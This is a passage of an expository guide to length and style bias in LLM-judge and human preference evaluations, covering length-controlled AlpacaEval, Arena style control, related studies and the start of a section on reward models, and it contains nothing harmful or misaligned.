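Padding tests cover answers that are longer and no better. Most long answers do contain more, and Hu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to account for that. They assume that the quality a judge sees in an answer $z$ to a prompt $x$ has two parts:

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

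$D$ is "desirability", which does not depend on length and covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. $H$ is "information mass", the amount of information in the answer, which generally grows with length. The researchers measured it by conditional entropy, a statistic that rises when text adds something new. Writing the same answer out three times triples its length but does not change its information mass.

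They tested each part by changing the instructions to GPT-4 Turbo. As in AlpacaEval 2, the same model was both baseline and judge, so a win rate of 50% meant no change. To test desirability, they held information mass roughly constant. Answers scored below 50% when they were pasted three times over, full of broad, unrelated details, biased, illogical, self-contradictory or toxic. Instructions to be relevant or logical raised the win rate. To test information mass, they asked for concise or detailed answers without mentioning quality. Concise answers had a win rate of 16.0%, and detailed ones 65.8%.

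Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo write to five different word limits and compared the results with its usual answers, which averaged 364 words.

| Requested words | Average words written | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% |

The same model's win rate rose by 50 points between its shortest answers and those of about 700 words, then fell for longer answers even though information mass kept rising. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers lose desirability, for instance by becoming less consistent.

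These experiments make it unlikely that GPT-4 Turbo rewards word count itself, but they don't show that it gives information the right weight. A user with a simple question may prefer a 150-word answer to a 700-word one, even though the longer answer contains more information. In one example, a user asked whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 Turbo preferred a rambling answer of more than 500 words, while people preferred a much shorter one.

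The same paper includes a case very close to the team's: TÜLU 2, a family of open models with versions from before and after DPO. DPO made the models' answers longer, raising the smallest model's average from 204 to 283 words. The researchers measured the gain from DPO first against AlpacaEval's usual baseline answers, then against baseline answers about as long as the model's own.

| Model size | Win rate, usual baseline | Win rate, length-matched baseline |
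|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3.6% → 8.3% | 5.8% → 9.0% |
| 13B | 4.4% → 10.8% | 8.1% → 13.2% |
| 70B | 7.3% → 15.7% | 10.9% → 17.9% |

All these win rates are near the bottom of the scale, where percentage points measure progress poorly. On the Bradley–Terry strength scale, matching lengths reduces the 7B model's gain from 0.89 to 0.47, the 13B model's from 0.98 to 0.55, and the 70B model's from 0.85 to 0.57. Length therefore accounts for between a third and a half of the apparent improvement. Not all of that share is bias, because matching lengths also removes credit for useful information in the longer answers.

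A judge that isn't misled by an answer's length can still be misled by the information in it. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that judge answers to questions about images. In one example, the question is about the name of a park. The judge prefers an answer that gives a name, supposedly read from a bench, over the correct answer that the image doesn't show the name. When asked the question directly, the same model correctly replies that the name can't be determined.

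The researchers had GPT-4o mark which answer in each pair was more informative, without showing it the image. They then compared how accurate judges were when people preferred the more informative answer with how accurate they were when people preferred the less informative one. On one benchmark, the gap in accuracy was 59 points for GPT-4o, 53 for Llama 3.2 90B and 41 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. After the researchers equalised the lengths of the answers, the gaps were 45, 40 and 34 points.

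As with length, some gap would exist even if the judge picked the more informative answer only as often as people did. The gap would be about 28 points for a judge with GPT-4o's overall accuracy on this benchmark. The published figures imply that GPT-4o picked the more informative answer in about 82% of pairs, compared with 68% for people. GPT-4o is therefore biased toward informative answers relative to people's votes, and a correction for length would remove only part of that bias.

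### How much people like long answers

Dubois and colleagues reported that AlpacaFarm's crowd-workers preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, compared with 64% for its simulated annotators. The crowd-workers preferred answers with lists 69% of the time, compared with 63% for the simulated annotators.

People's preference for longer answers may explain an odd result in AlpacaFarm. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO on human preferences had a human win rate of 55.1%, while ChatGPT had 52.9%. The difference could be chance, but even a tie would be surprising. Dubois and colleagues thought the likely reason was that they had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. On AlpacaEval, which uses a slightly different judge, ChatGPT without the limit had a win rate of 89%, and the PPO model had 44%.

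AlpacaEval's developers at first made no correction for length or style because people and judges had similar preferences in these data. They had built the benchmark to compare models during development, and their goal was to match people's preferences. Problems appeared when others began to use it as a public leaderboard. Dubois and colleagues explain in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the judge's biases could be gamed in ways that people's could not. Two judges can prefer the longer answer equally often on an existing set of answers and still react differently to answers written to exploit that preference.

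Hu and colleagues also found little difference between people and the judge. They recruited 25 researchers and professionals from the technology industry to compare concise and detailed answers with the usual baseline.

| Model writing the answers | People: concise → detailed | Judge: concise → detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 10.8% → 61.6% | 16.0% → 65.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.7% → 46.1% | 11.1% → 50.8% |
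| Qwen1.5 72B | 9.2% → 45.5% | 13.2% → 42.7% |

Asking GPT-4 Turbo for detail instead of brevity raised its win rate by 51 points with people and 50 with the judge. For Qwen, the rise was 36 points with people and 30 with the judge. These participants liked detail at least as much as the judge did, so a team trying to predict their votes would have had no reason to correct the judge for length. We can't tell from the votes whether the participants were right to like detail so much.

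Other comparisons give mixed results on whether judges favour longer answers more than people do. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in multiple languages, people leaned towards longer answers slightly more than judges did, though no answer exceeded 300 words. *DeepRepoQA* (2026), on questions about computer code, compared each answer's score from a panel of models with its score from people. The difference between the two scores had a correlation of only 0.18 with answer length, so length explained about 3% of the variation in that difference. However, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges favoured longer answers more than people did. Arena's voters have their own preferences about length and formatting, and in 2024 LMSYS, which then ran the site, introduced a ranking that adjusts for both.

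*AudioJudge* (2025) tested the difference more directly by using only pairs of spoken answers that people had rated as ties. Every judge model leaned towards the longer answer. Since people had no preference on these pairs, this is a bias relative to their votes. It did little harm to the judges' overall ranking of the models being compared, which still correlated above 0.9 with the human ranking. Ties made up only about 20% of the pairs, and the longer answers did not come mainly from particular models.

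The team can't count on the same protection. Nearly all of its longer answers come from the second checkpoint, so a preference for length would make most of the errors favour that checkpoint. Two checkpoints of one model are also likely to produce many pairs of answers similar in quality, where a small bias can decide which answer wins.

### Style, correctness and the overall grade

Length is only one of the surface features that can affect a judge. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) changed Arena-Hard's instructions so that the judge graded each answer on five criteria as well as overall. They then calculated how closely the score on each criterion tracked the overall score across models, averaging over four judges.

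| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The near-perfect correlation for style doesn't prove that style determined the overall grade, because the same judge gave all six grades and its general impression of an answer may have influenced the style grade. Correctness also correlates highly with the overall grade, because models that write well tend to make fewer mistakes.

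A second experiment gives better evidence because the researchers altered the answers directly. They took the answers of the top-scoring model, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, made one type of change at a time to all of them, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Compressing the answers as far as possible, with instructions not to change or remove any factual claim, lowered it by 63%. Rewriting them in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

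These penalties are hard to defend as measures of quality, because a wrong fact can do more harm than a terse or irritating answer. Some of the penalty for compression may still be fair, since a very short version can keep every fact but drop explanations that readers need. The experiment also had no human comparison. GPT-4o mini's priorities may be close to those of ordinary voters, since the fact-checking of Arena votes showed that people overlook factual errors too.

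Soumik did include people in a test of formatting. The paired answers had the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, which adds headings, bold text and bullet points. On the same scale from −1 to +1, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. For every judge except Llama, this preference was larger than the effect of length. Two people judged 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On those pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. Two annotators are too few to establish what people in general prefer, but the largest gap between a judge and their average was 40 percentage points.

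Testing a judge for length bias alone can be falsely reassuring. As a judge, Claude Sonnet 4 did not favor filler but strongly favored markdown. If fine-tuning taught the team's model to use more headings and bullet points, this judge could raise the second checkpoint's win rate even if the answers stayed the same length.

The largest recent disagreement between a judge and people is over short stories. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (November 2026) compared stories by models trained to reason before answering with stories by models without that training. Seven undergraduates read 60 pairs, 40 with GPT-5 against GPT-4o and 20 with DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. The judge, a combination of several prompted models, scored each story separately for qualities such as empathy and engagement. It gave the reasoning model's story the higher average score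 in 59 of the 60 pairs (98.3%), while the students gave reasoning models 55.2% of their votes.

Those two percentages are not quite comparable. A judge that found a slight advantage for the same side in every pair would choose that side every time, while seven readers with different tastes would split their votes. The students' tastes differed so much that any two of them agreed only slightly more often than chance. But the judge also went against the students' overall preference in the DeepSeek pairs. It chose R1 in 19 of 20, while the students gave R1 only 42.9% of their votes, which is close enough to an even split to be chance.

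Answer length doesn't explain the judge's preference. The judge gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. The two DeepSeek models' sentences hardly differed in length, so something else must explain its preference for R1, but the study did not establish what.

The researchers had checked this judge against people before using it. On an earlier collection of 97 stories, its scores correlated with average human ratings at 0.64, higher than the scores of any single model they tried. That collection included work by much weaker models, and the differences in quality were large. On the new DeepSeek pairs, where both stories came from strong models, the judge's overall choice matched the students' only 30% of the time.

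## The length-controlled win rate

The team's second checkpoint wins more often and writes longer answers, so the team needs to know how much of the gain would remain if the lengths were equal. The length-controlled win rate estimates this. The software fits a statistical model to the judge's existing preferences, then uses it to predict what they would have been if the answers had been equally long. The judge itself never compares answers of equal length.

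### The causal question

Dubois and colleagues asked what a model's AlpacaEval win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Swapping one model for another can change the judge's preference directly, because the new model's answers may be more accurate or clearer, or indirectly, because they may be longer and the judge may favour longer answers. Statisticians call a variable that carries an indirect effect, such as length here, a mediator. The effect that remains when the mediator is held fixed is the controlled direct effect. The length-controlled win rate estimates this effect with the length difference fixed at zero.

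This definition counts everything that depends on length as part of the indirect effect, including useful information that only a longer answer has room for. A model that explains twenty state names instead of five may therefore lose some of the credit for the other fifteen. Dubois and colleagues assume that an evaluator wants to compare models as if their answers were equally long, and they call this assumption a simplification.

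### The regression

The statistical model is a logistic regression, which turns a sum of terms into a probability. For a prompt $x$, an evaluated model $m$ and a baseline $b$, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the evaluated model's answer is

$$q = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta_x}{s}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

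With only the model term, this would be the Bradley–Terry formula, with $\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$ as the two strengths.

In the length term, $\Delta_x$ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences. The tanh function gives 0 when the two answers are equally long, 0.76 when the model's is one standard deviation longer, and 0.96 when it is two standard deviations longer. It levels off at 1 for much longer answers and at −1 for much shorter ones. Dubois and colleagues chose this shape because they expected extra length to have strongly diminishing returns. The coefficient $\phi_m$ is the length effect for this model. It is positive if the judge prefers the model's answers more on prompts where they are relatively long than on prompts where they are relatively short.

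The instruction term reflects that some prompts are harder for the baseline than others. The number $\gamma_x$ measures this difficulty, and $\psi_m$ measures how closely the evaluated model's results follow it. The term makes the other estimates more precise by accounting for some of the variation between prompts. It isn't meant to remove a bias, since changing the model doesn't change a prompt's difficulty.

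The software first fits all the leaderboard's models together, with $\psi_m - \psi_b$ fixed at 1, to get one difficulty estimate for each prompt. It then keeps those estimates and fits $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ separately for each model, so adding a model to the leaderboard leaves the older scores unchanged. With 128 models and 805 prompts, the 103,040 preferences are ample for estimating the leaderboard's 1,189 parameters, but the software estimates a new model's three parameters from only that model's 805 preferences.

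To get the corrected rate, the software sets the length term to zero and averages the predictions over the prompts:

$$\text{win rate}^{LC}(m,b) = 100 \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)$$

The result still behaves like a win rate because swapping the two models reverses the sign of every term, so their rates add up to 100%.

The shared difficulty estimates depend on the judge and the baseline, but not on the evaluated model. The published estimates come from GPT-4 Turbo's judgments of answers against its own. A team that has to use a new judge should re-estimate them from that judge's verdicts on the older models' answers before calculating a corrected rate.

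### A worked example

If the second checkpoint has a model term of −0.2, a length coefficient of 0.6, and answers one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, its length term is 0.6 × 0.76, or 0.46. Without the instruction term, its raw win rate is σ(−0.2 + 0.46), about 56%. Removing the length term as well lowers the win rate to σ(−0.2), about 45%. The judge preferred the checkpoint's longer answers, but the regression predicts that it would prefer the baseline's if the lengths were equal.

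Suppose the first checkpoint's answers were as long as the baseline's and its model term was −0.32, so its raw and corrected rates are both 42%. Fine-tuning then raised the raw rate by 14 points and the corrected rate by 3, so by the regression's estimate, length accounts for nearly four-fifths of the gain. The model terms can also be used to predict the second checkpoint's win rate against the first at equal lengths, which is σ(−0.2 + 0.32), or 53%.

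With the instruction term included, the software repeats the calculation for every prompt. If the term were +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, the second checkpoint's corrected probabilities would be 69% and 23%, which average 46%, close to the simpler estimate.

### Asking the same model to write more or less

If the correction works, a model's score should not change much when its user asks for longer answers. Dubois and colleagues tested this on six models. Each model answered the AlpacaEval prompts normally, when told to give as much detail as possible, and when told to be as concise as possible without omitting necessary information. The last column of the table converts the change from concise to detailed answers into Bradley–Terry strength, because percentage-point changes in the middle of the scale are hard to compare with those at the bottom.

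| Model | Raw: concise / normal / detailed | Corrected: concise / normal / detailed | Change in strength: raw → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 / 50.0 / 64.3 | 41.9 / 50.0 / 51.6 | 1.80 → 0.39 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7 / 18.3 / 24.6 | 23.0 / 23.7 / 23.2 | 0.72 → 0.01 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 / 15.8 / 23.2 | 21.6 / 30.2 / 33.8 | 1.07 → 0.62 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 15.7 / 24.4 | 18.2 / 25.3 / 30.3 | 1.16 → 0.67 |
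| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 / 9.2 / 12.8 | 15.8 / 19.3 / 22.0 | 0.61 → 0.41 |
| Alpaca-7B | 2.0 / 2.6 / 2.9 | 4.5 / 5.9 / 6.8 | 0.38 → 0.44 |

GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate varied by 41 points across the three versions, and its length-controlled win rate varied by 10. On average across the models, the correction reduced the standard deviation between versions from about 25% to 10% of the score.

The correction removed nearly all of the change for Mixtral and more than three-quarters of it for GPT-4 Turbo, but only about two-fifths for the older GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Claude 2.1 still gained 5 points over its normal corrected score when asked for detail. Some of the remaining change may reflect real differences in quality, since asking for detail can improve the content and asking for brevity can remove something useful. Even so, a team that changes its model's default verbosity shouldn't assume that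 the corrected rate will stay the same.

### Which models rose and fell

The baseline's answers average 2,049 characters, longer than most models' answers, so the correction usually raises a score. These are some of the changes on the leaderboard of March 2024:

| Model | Average length in characters | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate | Places gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | +20 |
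| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4% | 32.7% | +10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | +5 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | −8 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | −8 |

The Snorkel model, a fine-tuned version of a small open model, was ahead of Claude 3 Opus before the correction and 10 points behind it afterwards. Proprietary models generally rose, and open models trained on preferences fell the most. The correction also raised the ranking's Spearman correlation with Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98.

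Dubois and colleagues write that this pattern is consistent with open models having exploited AlpacaEval's length bias, since their developers may have been training them to do well on the benchmark. The pattern doesn't show that the developers exploited the bias on purpose, because training on preferences tends to lengthen answers anyway, as it did for TÜLU 2.

The correction can matter just as much between two versions of one model. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared two ways of choosing the preferred answer in each DPO training pair. When GPT-4o chose, the resulting model did unexpectedly badly on AlpacaEval 2. Its answers were about 200 characters longer than the other model's, and the paper names the length correction as the likely cause. That is possible, but the correction lowers a longer-winded model's score only as far as the regression attributes the judge's preference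 for that model to length, not by a fixed amount per character. Comparing the raw win rates and the fitted length coefficients would help show whether the correction caused the low score.

### Why the length coefficient has a penalty

A correction that raises the scores of short answers can reward a model for shortening its worst answers. Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4. They kept the answers that were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut all the others to a few characters. The raw win rate was 3.7%. But because the uncut answers were long and good while the others were short and bad, the regression attributed the losses to length. It predicted that the same model would do well if its answers were as long as the baseline's, which gave a corrected rate of 25.9%.

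Regularisation fixes this by penalising large values of $\phi_m$ during fitting, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model term first and uses length only for the remainder. With the penalty, the score of the truncated answers fell to 12.2%. That is still more than three times the raw rate, but truncation would have lowered the corrected rate, because every GPT-4 release on the leaderboard had a corrected rate of at least 30% with its answers intact. Dubois and colleagues made the penalty weak enough to have no noticeable effect on ordinary models.

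### Simpler corrections

The *length-balanced* win rate averages two win rates, one for the prompts on which the evaluated model wrote more than the baseline and one for those on which it wrote less. Suppose the second checkpoint's answer is longer on 700 prompts, where it wins 60% of the time, and shorter on 105, where it wins 40%. The raw rate is 57.4% and the balanced rate is 50%. Because half of the balanced rate depends on only 105 prompts, its standard error is 2.6 points, compared with 1.7 for the raw rate. The balanced rate also ignores the size of the length differences, so the longer answers could be longer by 300 words while the shorter ones are shorter by 10.

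The *length-normalised* win rate divides the raw rate by a function of the average length difference. Dubois and colleagues tried several functions and got the best results from a scaled logistic curve. The method is easy to compute, but the result no longer behaves like a win rate, because two models' scores against each other need not add up to 100%.

| Method | Relative variation between concise, normal and detailed answers | Points gained by truncating bad answers |
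|---|---|---|
| Raw | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 40.8 |

Truncation would have raised GPT-4's length-balanced win rate to about 44%, because the few answers longer than the baseline's would have been good and counted for half the score. Length normalisation was less vulnerable to truncation than the regression was. Dubois and colleagues still chose the regression because it did better on the other measures, gives an interpretable win rate, and estimates a defined causal effect.

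Another approach is to compare answers of about the same length, as Hu and colleagues did with AdapAlpaca, the source of the length-matched results for TÜLU 2. GPT-4 Turbo wrote baseline answers to five word limits, and the judge compares a model's answer with the baseline from the same 200-word band. This method uses the judge's actual verdicts, so it doesn't have to predict what the judge would have preferred. But the lengths match only roughly, and GPT-4 Turbo may pad its answer when told to write 900 words about a simple question. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes GPT-4 Turbo can write equally well at any length.

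A team can also match lengths without new answers by using only the prompts on which its model and the baseline wrote similar amounts. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of judge reliability, rechecked AlpacaEval results this way, keeping answers within 25% of the baseline's length, and also fitted a logistic length adjustment for each model. Qwen3-Next-80B beat the larger Qwen3-235B on the raw win rate and still won under both corrections with all three judges tested. The corrections were needed because Qwen3-Next-80B also wrote longer answers, so length bias could have explained its raw win. Agreement between two corrections that fail in different ways is better evidence than either alone, although the matched subset may contain few prompts if one model's answers are nearly always longer.

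*WildBench* (2024), a benchmark built from real users' requests, adjusts for length by changing individual verdicts. Its judge decides whether one answer is much better, slightly better, or equal to the other. If the winner is only slightly better and more than $K$ characters longer, the verdict becomes a tie. A much better answer gets a full win at any length. *WildBench* uses a threshold of 500 characters, which gave the closest match to Arena's ratings of the several tried. The rule made little difference, since the correlation over 14 models was 0.976 with it and 0.973 without it. The rule is easy to understand and users can set their own $K$, but one extra character can turn a slight win into a tie.

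### Arena's style control

Arena's adjustment for length and formatting applies the same kind of regression to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, which adds style terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_k c_k z_k\Big)$$

The four style features were the numbers of tokens, headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature, LMSYS took the difference between the two answers, divided it by their sum, and standardised the result to get $z_k$. By this measure, answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ much more than answers of 500 and 520. The coefficient $c_k$ shows how strongly voters' choices follow that feature after the regression accounts for model strength.

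Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249. Between two equally strong models, a difference of one standard deviation in relative length raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. The coefficients for formatting were between 0.019 and 0.031. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the coefficient for lists then included part of the effect of length.

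After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), which runs its own voting arena with similar adjustments, the style-controlled ranking has been Arena's default since May 2025. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

Arena estimates one length coefficient from all its votes, while AlpacaEval estimates a separate one for each model. The shared coefficient helps when one model's answers are always long, because the effect of length on votes can also be estimated from comparisons between other models. But using one coefficient means assuming that voters reward extra length equally, whichever model wrote the answer.

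An experiment with Arena-Hard, where the same method corrects an AI judge's verdicts, shows how that assumption can affect scores. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports the scores of Llama 3.1 70B under different style instructions.

| Instruction to the model | Raw score | Style-controlled score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Give more detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
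| Use more markdown | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Use no markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Asking for detail raised the raw score by 9 points, and the correction removed the whole gain. The paper concludes that nobody can game the corrected score through length or markdown. The results support this for attempts to raise the score, but the regression also overcorrected. Extra markdown hardly changed the raw score, yet it lowered the corrected one by almost 7 points, probably because the regression deducted the usual reward for markdown from a model that had not received it.

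The second version of Arena-Hard includes this kind of length control, and developers use it to compare fine-tuned models. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), a version of Qwen3-4B trained to limit the length of its responses had a corrected score of 17.3 on difficult prompts, against 16.6 for a version that wrote much more. The confidence intervals overlapped, so the corrected scores alone don't show which version is better.

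The largest recent test of style control on human votes comes from Compar:IA, a public arena run by the French government. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 French votes on 116 models. Adjusting for formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure moved 36 models by at least ten places. The site's own leaderboard has an optional control for length and formatting only. In July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

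Zilinskas and colleagues could not show that changes of that size made the ranking more accurate. They compared the raw and adjusted rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, using the 38 models that the index also covers. The Spearman correlation with the index was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. Models that used more bold text, lists and headers also tended to have higher raw ratings. Voters may be swayed by formatting, or better models may organise their answers better, and the votes are consistent with either explanation. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

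### Can a regression separate length from quality?

LMSYS pointed out the same difficulty in its own method. A step-by-step explanation is longer than a bare answer and often better. A regression that includes length but doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning will attribute the effects of both to length.

This can happen within a single model. Suppose the second checkpoint writes long answers about subjects it knows well and short ones about subjects it doesn't. Its long answers win more often because of what it knows, but the regression can't separate this effect from that of length, so the estimate of $\phi_m$ is too large. If the checkpoint's answers are longer than the baseline's overall, its corrected rate is then too low. The truncation trick deliberately creates the same pattern in a model whose answers are mostly short, so the error raises its corrected rate. The shared difficulty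 estimates help only if the same prompts are also hard for other models.

Another problem arises when one model's answers are almost always longer, which is quite likely after preference training. The regression then has few or no prompts near zero length difference, where it has to make its prediction. Suppose a model's answers are between two and four standard deviations longer than the baseline's on every prompt. The tanh function gives values between 0.96 and 1.00, so the length term is practically a constant, and the data can't distinguish it from the model term. A raw win rate of 56% fits all of these combinations almost equally well:

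| Model term | Length coefficient | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.0 | 56% | 56% |
| −0.06 | 0.3 | 56% | 49% |
| −0.36 | 0.6 | 56% | 41% |

The penalty then pushes the length coefficient toward small values, so the correction may remove too little of the length effect. The team can check for this by plotting the length differences before relying on the correction. If hardly any of the second checkpoint's answers are as short as the baseline's, a comparison with length-matched baseline answers is safer.

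An odd result from Hu and colleagues may be an example of this. They had GPT-4 Turbo write answers under five word limits and compared them with its normal answers. From the shortest limit to the longest, the corrected win rates were 43.8%, 47.4%, 51.0%, 54.3% and 36.2%. Between the last two limits, the raw rate fell by 4 points, but the corrected rate fell by 18. The longest answers averaged two and a half times the length of the normal ones, so very few of them can have been compared with a normal answer of similar length.

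The regression also assumes that one length coefficient fits all of a model's answers. In the French votes, a difference of one standard deviation in length went with 45% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6% higher odds among longer ones. AlpacaEval's tanh flattens the effect of large differences in length between two answers, but doesn't account for how long both answers are. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of biases in reward models, similarly argues that an adjustment learned across all of AlpacaEval's prompts may not hold for new ones, because people may want detail in a travel plan but not in a conversion from miles to kilometres.

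Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, tested whether the corrected rate still depends on length. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to obey word limits, then had it answer the AlpacaEval prompts under looser and tighter limits. Its corrected rate ranged from 23% to 29%, about the gap on the official leaderboard between the original Llama 3 8B (22.9%) and Mistral Medium (28.6%), a much stronger model at the time. A developer could therefore gain several points by searching for the length that scores best. The test doesn't show how much of the variation was unrelated to quality, since an answer limited to very few words may really be worse.

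Hu and colleagues object that the correction moves the win rate away from human judgments. The judge's raw win rates for GPT-4 Turbo's concise and detailed answers were within about 5 points of those from the study participants' votes. The corrected rate was 24 points too high for the concise answers and 7 points too low for the detailed ones.

That comparison is not an entirely fair test of the correction, because the participants compared answers of different lengths, while the corrected rate estimates what the win rate would be if the lengths were equal. Hu and colleagues also had people compare the same answers with AdapAlpaca's length-matched baseline, which comes closer to the question that Dubois and colleagues asked. The table includes a third set of answers, written under an instruction to be detailed, relevant and logical.

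| Model: concise / detailed / detailed, relevant and logical | Corrected win rate | People's win rate, length-matched baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35.2 / 54.1 / 49.4 | 29.6 / 56.0 / 58.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 25.7 / 38.6 / 42.6 | 7.2 / 42.0 / 51.6 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 31.0 / 38.5 / 40.6 | 8.6 / 40.0 / 43.2 |

For the detailed answers, the corrected rate was within 4 points of the human result for all three models. For the concise answers, it was too high by 6 points for GPT-4 Turbo and by about 20 for the other two. When the judge compared length-matched pairs directly, its win rate was always within about 1 point of the human result. If a team can run new comparisons, matching lengths therefore looks more reliable than predicting the result, at least for answers much shorter than the baseline's. The evidence comes from one group of participants and one judge.

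Dubois and colleagues make limited claims for their method. They tested it only on AlpacaEval, with its fairly simple English prompts and its particular instructions to the judge, and they did not try to solve the other problems of AI judges. In reply to the worry that the method discards quality, they argue that evaluators usually want to compare models and shouldn't get a different answer because someone added a request for detail to the prompt. They also point to the better agreement with Arena. For other biases, such as a preference for lists, they suggest adding more terms to the regression, though the experience with markdown on Arena-Hard suggests that each new term can also overcorrect.

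A surprising ranking can also remain after correcting for length. On the corrected AlpacaEval leaderboard, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B had a win rate of 44.7%, ahead of the larger Llama 3 70B at 34.4%. Their raw rates were 40.5% and 33.2%, so the correction widened the gap. WildBench and Arena-Hard both rank the larger model higher. The WildBench paper attributes AlpacaEval's result to its task selection and judge prompting, which a length correction cannot fix.

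### Stating the length in the prompt

Yuan and colleagues argue that the problem originates in the prompts, which don't specify how long a response should be. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for two sentences or several pages, and no length correction can determine which the user wanted. Their benchmark, AlpacaEval-LI, removes the ambiguity by adding a word limit to each prompt.

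The limit for each prompt is the word count of the shortest answer from GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large. That answer is also the baseline, so the baseline always meets the limit. An evaluated answer that goes over the limit loses automatically. Otherwise, the judge compares it with the baseline in the usual way, without being told the limit. The benchmark uses 802 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, because the other three already specified a length.

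| Model | Answers over the limit | Win rate with limits | Standard length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 49.3% | 29.2% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 35.7% | 57.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 37.0% | 32.9% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.2% | 38.5% | 34.4% |

Llama 3 70B goes from last to first because its answers stay within the length limits. Among answers that did so, GPT-4 Turbo won about 58% and Llama 3 70B about 43%, although the two models met the limit on different prompts. The benchmark's win rate therefore combines answer quality with compliance with one kind of instruction, and a team should report the two separately.

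A model gains nothing on this benchmark by writing past the length limit, but the judge can still favour the longer answer within it. The baseline's answer is exactly as long as the limit, so a model that obeys the limit can match its length but not exceed it. Yuan and colleagues tested only maximum lengths, counted in words and stated in one fixed phrase. They note that people may really prefer longer answers, and that researchers still need to find out what lengths people want for different requests.

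## Scoring answers with a reward model, and how length enters the score

A reward model scores one answer at a time, so there is no baseline answer to match for length. To interpret the second checkpoint's higher average score, the team needs to know how much the score rises with length and whether the extra text improves the answers enough to justify the increase.

### How preferences become scores

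Most reward models begin as a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers add a final layer that turns the model's internal representation of a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ into a single number, $r(x, y)$. They then train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person preferred one answer ($y_w$) and rejected the other ($y_l$). For each pair, training reduces the loss

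$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

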